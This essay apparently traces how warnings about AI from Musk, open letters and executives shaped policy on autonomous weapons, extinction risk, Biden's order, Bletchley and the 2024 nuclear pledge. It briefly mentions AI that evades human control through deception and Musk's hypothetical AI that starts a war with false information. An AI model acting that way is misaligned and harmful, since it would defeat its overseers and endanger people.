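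KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reports that the governors listened closely, but that some doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development. Musk soon moderated his message. Korosec's *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that he distinguished insight from oversight on a Tesla earnings call in August, saying the government should understand what was going on before deciding which rules were appropriate. He also said he did not want to stop AI development.

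Governors could not create a federal agency, and Musk had just lost his regular access to the people who could. He had resigned from Trump's advisory councils in June, when the president announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The administration then favored promoting AI over regulating it. An executive order of February 2019 told agencies to promote AI and reduce barriers to its use, and White House guidance in 2020 warned them against rules that would needlessly hamper innovation. Companies did not have to report on the training of their most powerful models until Biden ordered it in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and new warnings, some from Musk.

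Musk's meetings therefore had not led to a new regulatory agency. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his years of trying to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI had been futile. His money may have had more effect, because it helped to establish the Future of Life Institute, which organised the first big public appeal for an AI weapons ban six months after his gift.

### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

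Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had the idea for that appeal, according to GBH (2015). The institute published it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, lists 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 were AI and robotics researchers. Musk signed, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their definition excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. Because the ban was limited to "offensive" weapons, defensive systems such as the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles could still be allowed.

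The signatories mainly feared an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, require no rare and expensive materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. They predicted that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also worried that military uses would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. Pueyo treats this worry as evidence that researchers were partly protecting their own field, but the signatories were open about it and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

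In August 2017 a smaller group, made up of founders of AI and robotics companies, wrote to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty under which governments were discussing autonomous weapons. Morris (2017) counted 116 signatories, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The number later rose to 137, from 28 countries, according to UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, which describes the letter as the first joint position by companies on the subject.

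The founders asked for less than many news reports suggested. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), as published by RoboticsTomorrow, they "entreat" governments to work hard at finding ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects. They end by asking governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers. The letter does not mention a treaty or a ban, though Morris noticed that the accompanying press release called for a ban. Campaigners wanted something more specific, according to Stop Killer Robots: negotiations by the end of 2018 on a new CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons. The letter's vaguer wording probably made it easier for company founders to sign, but it gave diplomats nothing specific to accept or refuse.

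### Why this was not a campaign about extinction

Neither letter depends on the claim that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. The humanitarian argument starts from the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. That makes those duties harder to fulfil and responsibility less clear when something goes wrong.

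The stability argument concerns states. The founders warned in 2017 that armed conflict could grow larger than ever and move too fast for people to follow. For instance, two armies with automated defences might escalate a border incident before either government had decided to fight. Such escalation could contribute to an existential catastrophe if it led to nuclear war, but that would take a long chain of events, and the signatories did not rely on this argument.

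A ban on autonomous weapons would leave companies free to train more capable general-purpose models. It also would not prevent the danger Musk described to the governors, of an AI starting a war by spreading false information, because such an AI would need no weapons of its own. He imagined a system managing a portfolio of defence shares that sends an airliner over a war zone and then tells the combatants that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

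Campaigners had a practical reason to begin with weapons. In a 2015 interview that Pueyo quotes, Russell said he knew of no large movement to regulate AI in general, because nobody knew how to write the rules. He said nuclear regulation deals with objects and materials, while AI regulation would have to deal with software that nobody could yet describe. A weapon that selects and attacks targets is easier to define, although governments have argued about that definition for more than a decade.

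### How a few states can block a ban

The CCW, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and in December 2016 they agreed to set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group's first meeting was due to open in August 2017, on the day the founders released their letter, but the organisers had cancelled it because some states had not paid their contributions.

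The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even a large majority that wants a ban must accept wording that the most reluctant state can tolerate, or get no agreement. In December 2021 a review conference of the 125 member states ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because Russia, the United States and others opposed one, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the Swiss delegation complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

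Supporters of a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Diplomats quoted by A News in 2021 objected that such a treaty would do little if the countries building the weapons stayed out. Advocates reply that the mine treaty changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. That was true for many years, but the effect has weakened. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

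### What Washington preferred

The United States had a policy on autonomous weapons before any of the famous signatories became involved. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires that these weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for most systems that can select and attack targets on their own, approval by senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt from this approval, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 but kept the phrase about human judgment, which is deliberately more flexible than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners demand.

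In Geneva, American diplomats supported eleven non-binding guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. According to Stern, the American delegation argued in 2021 that another non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires and promote responsible behaviour.

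American officials have defended this position by arguing that better sensors and automated targeting might reduce civilian deaths, so a broad ban could prevent weapons more humane than existing ones. They have also said that existing law is adequate and that it is too early to write rules for weapons that are still changing. Stern puts more weight on the size of the American and Russian arms industries. Competition with China also matters. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover almost nothing.

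A government that gave up autonomous weapons would also have trouble checking whether its rivals had done the same. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, since the difference may be in the software. A News reports that public information does not always show how far people were involved in particular attacks.

In February 2023 the State Department proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and launched a revised version that November. By the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states committed to legal reviews, training, testing, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is the main American diplomatic product on the subject, and much of its content resembles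 the Pentagon's directive. This suggests that it came far more from officials than from Musk or the other signatories.

### UN votes and the 2026 review conference

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with American support. By December 2025 the United States had changed sides and voted against that year's resolution, as did five other countries, including Russia, Israel and North Korea. The following October, 163 states supported another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

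UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the CCW's review conference that November launch negotiations. The expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but not on its legal status. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument over two more years. The experts may, but need not, recommend making it a binding protocol. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that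 week. Trump and Xi reached a separate understanding on military AI the same month.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the 2015 letter, complained that states had settled for another round of talk "for the 14th year". The letters can have started little of this process, because it was under way before they were written. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in November 2012, Stop Killer Robots began its campaign the next spring, and the CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold talks. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British group that was using it two years before Musk and Hawking signed a letter containing it. The 2015 letter preceded the decision to turn informal meetings into a formal expert group and may have contributed to it, but campaigners and sympathetic governments were already pressing for such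 a group.

The signatories brought publicity and technical credibility, which made it harder to dismiss the issue as science fiction, but they did not change the American position. Some signatories later changed their views. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis, who had signed, co-wrote the announcement.

### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

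In 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict autonomous weapons through its terms for supplying the Pentagon. It had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and it did not allow the military to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it permit every lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February, but he did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving those systems.

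The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. The second point has some force, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But a company may know better than its customer where its product fails, and Anthropic was free to decline the work. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that could expose the military to foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

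Amodei had direct access to the Pentagon's leaders and a product they were already using on classified networks, which gave him more leverage than any signatory had in Geneva. A contract also requires neither consensus among 125 states nor a Senate vote. But it binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon had others. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons with senior officials' approval, that wording leaves the main decision with the Pentagon.

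## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot's popularity gave people who warned about AI an audience that Musk had not found among the governors in 2017. Over the next year they took their warnings to the White House, the Senate, Downing Street and the United Nations. They asked for a pause in development, a licensing agency and an international inspectorate. Governments adopted some of their language and a few of their lesser proposals.

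### The pause letter and Hinton's resignation

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this did not mean banning all AI research or withdrawing products already on sale. The letter's other requests included new regulators, liability for harm, and official tracking of very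 capable systems and large pools of computing power.

Musk, Stuart Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, and the institute had collected 27,565 signatures by early May. No laboratory paused, and Musk had registered a new AI company in Nevada two weeks before the letter appeared. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not yet training GPT-5.

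The letter had more effect on legislators. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the European Union's AI Act replied with their own letter. They disagreed with the first letter's more alarmist passages but shared its concern about speed, and they asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on AI.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who replied that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that tensions between researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future catastrophe were already several years old but became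 more visible through media coverage, open letters and social media posts.

On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, where he had worked since 2013. His research on neural networks underlies most modern AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) says he mainly wanted to be free to criticise the company. But Hinton had rejected that interpretation on the day of the report, saying he left so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He had no policy to propose, but he had given up his job to speak and had no product to sell, so officials had less reason to doubt his motives than those of a chief executive.

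### The White House and the Senate in May

Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also attended, so the executives had access to the official whose staff coordinates arms-control policy. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and that he hoped they could "educate us" about what was needed, the Associated Press reported.

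The administration chose the subject, and its invitation, quoted in Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023), proposed discussing risks in "current and near-term AI development". According to the White House (2023) readout, the group discussed transparency, testing and protection against attacks on AI systems. The readout does not mention extinction or any international agreement. The executives committed only to further discussion. That morning the administration had announced a public event at which hackers would test several companies' models, and $140 million for research institutes.

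Altman suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May that the government consider licensing and testing AI models above a certain level of capability, according to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Senator Dick Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for an international body, although he knew this sounded naive. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to accept, because it had power over the companies and the supply of chips. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, also wanted an international agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with licensing and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

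Extinction received little attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered at length about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not say how.

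Durbin called it historic that large companies would "plead with us to regulate them". The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, the Republican Lindsey Graham and two other senators among the supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing. In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences from an independent oversight body, close to what Altman had requested. Congress did not enact it, and by May 2025 Altman was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

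### An atomic agency for AI

Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever explained the international part of the plan on 22 May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. This body would oversee projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, with powers to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt some of these measures voluntarily, then individual countries would make them compulsory, and the international body would come last. The founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI improved each year. They wanted to exempt less capable models from licences and audits.

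The real IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept the agency's inspections. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure. They also seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, so member states negotiated an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself.

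Applying nuclear-style inspections to AI is difficult partly because uranium and plutonium are easier to measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, wherever it is. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous AI, and the amount falls as researchers find more efficient methods. OpenAI's founders hoped that tracking computing and energy use would make inspection workable. Tracking could help locate a large training run, especially since few companies make the most advanced chips, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a finished model onto another country's servers.

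The politics may be harder still. IAEA inspectors verify promises that states have made in a treaty, and no such treaty exists for AI. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises also face few compulsory inspections, because each chooses which civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers and the most secrets to protect. The power to restrict deployment would make it stronger than the IAEA and closer to the authority that Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed in 1946, which the great powers rejected.

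António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June that he was sympathetic to an AI agency modelled on the IAEA but that only member states could create one. The expert body he appointed that autumn reported in 2024 and recommended a scientific panel and regular policy talks instead of an agency. The General Assembly set up both in 2025. Governments have not begun negotiating a body with the powers OpenAI described.

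### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not. The press release added that governments should also deal with the harm AI was already doing.

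The statement was meant to "open up discussion", according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It did not propose a pause, a licence or a treaty, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it, and a government could agree with all of it without changing anything.

Within two weeks of the statement's release, Guterres was telling reporters that the world had to take the developers' warnings seriously. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his plans for global AI governance as a direct response to the statement, and criticises him for treating it as the view of all experts when they were deeply divided. Von der Leyen repeated the sentence in her annual address that September, a few days before Oliver Dowden used it at the United Nations.

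### The Security Council and the companies' promises

Britain used its July presidency of the UN Security Council to arrange the Council's first meeting on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the members on 18 July that governments could not leave AI development to private companies and needed ways to test the companies' systems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of human extinction. Guterres called for a new UN body to help govern AI. Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should be discussing the subject. The Council adopted no resolution. Three years later, Altman and Amodei briefed it on similar dangers.

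On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Most of the promises covered only future models more powerful than any then available. The companies had adopted part of the testing that Altman proposed in May, but no one could penalise them for breaking the promises.

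On 13 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, brought Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other executives together with union and civil-rights leaders. More than 60 senators attended at least part of the closed meeting. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Musk told reporters afterwards that AI was a risk to civilisation and that there should probably be a federal AI department. Hawley stayed away and called the event a cocktail party for big technology companies. Eight more forums followed, including one partly about "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence but did not recommend a licensing agency.

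### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, probably more than any company had used by then. Those companies also had to describe how they protected the model and share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy, jobs and the screening of companies that make synthetic DNA. The order did not require developers to get a licence or give the government new power to stop them training a model.

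The executives easily pass the access test, because they had met Biden and several of the officials who worked on the order. The order also matches some of what they and others had requested. The pause letter's signatories had wanted officials to track powerful models and large pools of computing power, and the order provides for both. Its definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception, a typical concern of people who worry about existential risk.

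It is less clear that the famous signatories were responsible. In December, *Politico* reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation had helped to draft the order, and that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about existential risk, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological risks. This fits Kingdon's finding that specialists write the policy options after prominent people have drawn attention to a problem. Money from a less famous group of advocates may therefore have mattered more than anyone's signature.

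The timing also allows for other causes. Biden's staff had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and the White House readout of the May meeting describes the meeting as part of that work. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the effort, told a reporter that fake images of himself and cloned voices had alarmed Biden. Reed added that the president had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about. An order on discrimination, fraud and privacy would probably have come without any extinction warning. Advocates can most plausibly claim credit for the reporting rules for the largest models. Those rules were domestic regulation, and President Trump revoked them on his first day back in office.

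### Bletchley Park

At the end of March 2023 the British government published a plan for regulating AI lightly, which mentioned existential risk only as an example of an unlikely but severe danger. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and his office's account listed "existential threats" among the subjects they discussed. Two weeks later, on the eve of a meeting with Biden, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He also appointed Ian Hogarth to run a new government AI taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had written that April that companies needed to slow down in their race to build "God-like AI".

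The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak had invited China despite objections in his own party, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to try to include every leading AI power. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister, represented China. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, which might differ by country. Bengio would lead an international scientific report, and there would be further summits.

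Advocates pass the first three tests more convincingly here than with the American order. Sunak met them just before he announced the summit, and his government's emphasis changed within ten weeks. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the extinction statement and attributed it to leading AI experts. The declaration expresses concern about control problems "relating to alignment with human intent", which is how safety researchers describe the danger of an AI with the wrong aims. The international report resembles a proposal by Hassabis, who, according to Swoboda and colleagues, wanted an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel.

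The warnings are the most likely reason Sunak devoted the summit to catastrophic risk. Other causes could have produced an international meeting of some kind, but they don't explain that focus. The Group of Seven rich democracies had started its own AI talks in May, members of the European Parliament were asking for a summit, and Sunak wanted to show that Britain still had influence after leaving the European Union.

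The extinction warnings did not persuade Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to propose limits on AI. In his October speech he told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said Britain would not hurry to regulate something it did not yet understand. On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London that governments had to deal with all of AI's dangers, not just extinction. She asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the summit to announce an American AI safety institute, which would test models but could not stop a company from releasing one.

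The Bletchley summit was a success for advocates who wanted governments to talk about catastrophic AI risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses such risks, notes how suddenly the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The summit's declaration is one of the few texts on AI that the United States and China have both signed. But it is a political declaration that contains no limits or verification, and no negotiation on either followed. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

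Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed in California to begin government talks on AI. Bletchley may have made that easier, but Biden had his own reasons to want more contact with Beijing, which had suspended high-level military talks in 2022. American diplomacy on military AI also had different origins. The State Department proposed its political declaration on the subject in February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter.

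### Did the warnings serve regulatory capture?

Many critics thought the companies had more to gain from these warnings than the public did. Bristow and colleagues collect several versions of this claim, which can be combined into one argument:

1. When executives warn of extinction, officials come to believe that only the people building AI understand the danger, and so let them help write the rules.
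2. The executives ask for licences and audits, which large companies can afford more easily than new competitors.
3. Because they direct attention to future systems, they can support regulation in public and avoid it for the products they already sell.
4. The warnings therefore lead to rules that benefit the companies making them.

Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accused some chief executives of wanting a "cartel" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He invests in start-ups, so he also has an interest in the matter.

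The executives' access in 2023 supports the first premise, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates while playing down the danger of their products. Wealth may explain the access better than warnings do. Altman asked for licences, as the second premise requires, but OpenAI wanted to exempt less capable models, which would have spared most small companies, and Congress never created the licences. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, though a company hoping to burden its competitors with safety rules might have been expected to support it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

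There is better evidence that companies sought lighter rules for their existing products. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials about the AI Act the year before. The company argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a category with strict duties. The version the European Parliament approved that month did not place general-purpose models in that category, but it gave their developers other duties. OpenAI said it had described its safety practices at policymakers' request. In May 2023, two days after OpenAI proposed an international agency, Altman said in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the threat that week.

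But OpenAI did this lobbying months before the extinction warnings and relied on ordinary arguments about how customers use its models. The lobbying is evidence that the company wanted less regulation of its current products, but not that it invented a distant danger to get it. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes that stronger accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He notes that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused, and that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds after repeating the extinction warning. He claims that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

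The law's history does not fit this argument well. The final 2024 text was stricter on general-purpose models than the Commission's 2021 proposal. It places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, and its preamble repeats Bletchley's phrase about control and human intent. The Commission did not propose delaying important parts of the law until November 2025. In Europe, the warnings seem to have added to the companies' obligations. Kayser-Bril infers the executives' motives from what they stood to gain and doesn't claim to have evidence of a plan. His inference also cannot explain why Hinton, Bengio and many other academics signed, since they had no company to protect.

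### Did they distract from present harms?

The other common criticism is that focusing on extinction takes time away from addressing discrimination, disinformation and surveillance. A *Nature* editorial made this case in June 2023, and a House of Lords committee later concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter before Bletchley that the summit had excluded the people AI was already affecting.

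Swoboda and colleagues restate the criticism as a formal argument with two premises, both of which they doubt. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

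Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise than talk of extinction. They argue that executives were already powerful, and that companies still worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images after users found historical errors and bias. Government has also addressed immediate harms. Biden's order covered discrimination, fraud and jobs, and Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. The second premise assumes that attention to one danger always comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

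The paper's reply works well against the claim that governments forgot about present harms, but it is weaker on Bletchley. The paper compares the summit to climate conferences, which focus on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution, but disinformation and discriminatory software also cross borders. Some of its evidence comes from *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are often worried about extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

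Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

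Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still considered more likely. The one possible exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and in the larger third experiment the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

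These experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But reading a few headlines is likely to affect people much less than months of news coverage, and ministers deciding what to fund face different pressures from people answering a survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. For instance, the British government gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, and a survey cannot show what ministers would have done with that money if nobody had warned them about extinction.

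## Schmidt, Kissinger and the 2024 pledge on nuclear launch decisions

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by their two countries. Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger could claim some credit, since Schmidt had chaired a federal commission that recommended asking China for this commitment and Kissinger had discussed AI with Xi in person. But American officials had been promoting the idea themselves since 2022, and they negotiated the statement.

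### What the two presidents affirmed

The American text of the pledge is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". An official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The pledge is a political declaration that does not define human control or provide for verification.

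The Lima pledge covers only the final decision. Software could still search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might approve a launch because of a computer's false alarm without breaking the pledge. Washington had already promised more in July 2022, when it joined France and the United Kingdom in issuing *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. In it, the three governments said they would keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The Lima text does not mention informing those decisions.

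The pledge did not change American policy either. The three governments had described their 2022 commitment as consistent with long-standing policy. A month before Lima, a Biden memorandum had prohibited using AI to get around the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

National security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field. MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the US and China negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, because each already wanted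 to keep people in control for its own reasons.

### Schmidt's commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report in March 2021. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the US government state publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it do so in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The chapter also recommended that Washington press Russia, China and other nuclear states to say the same, and start a regular dialogue with China on how AI might affect a crisis.

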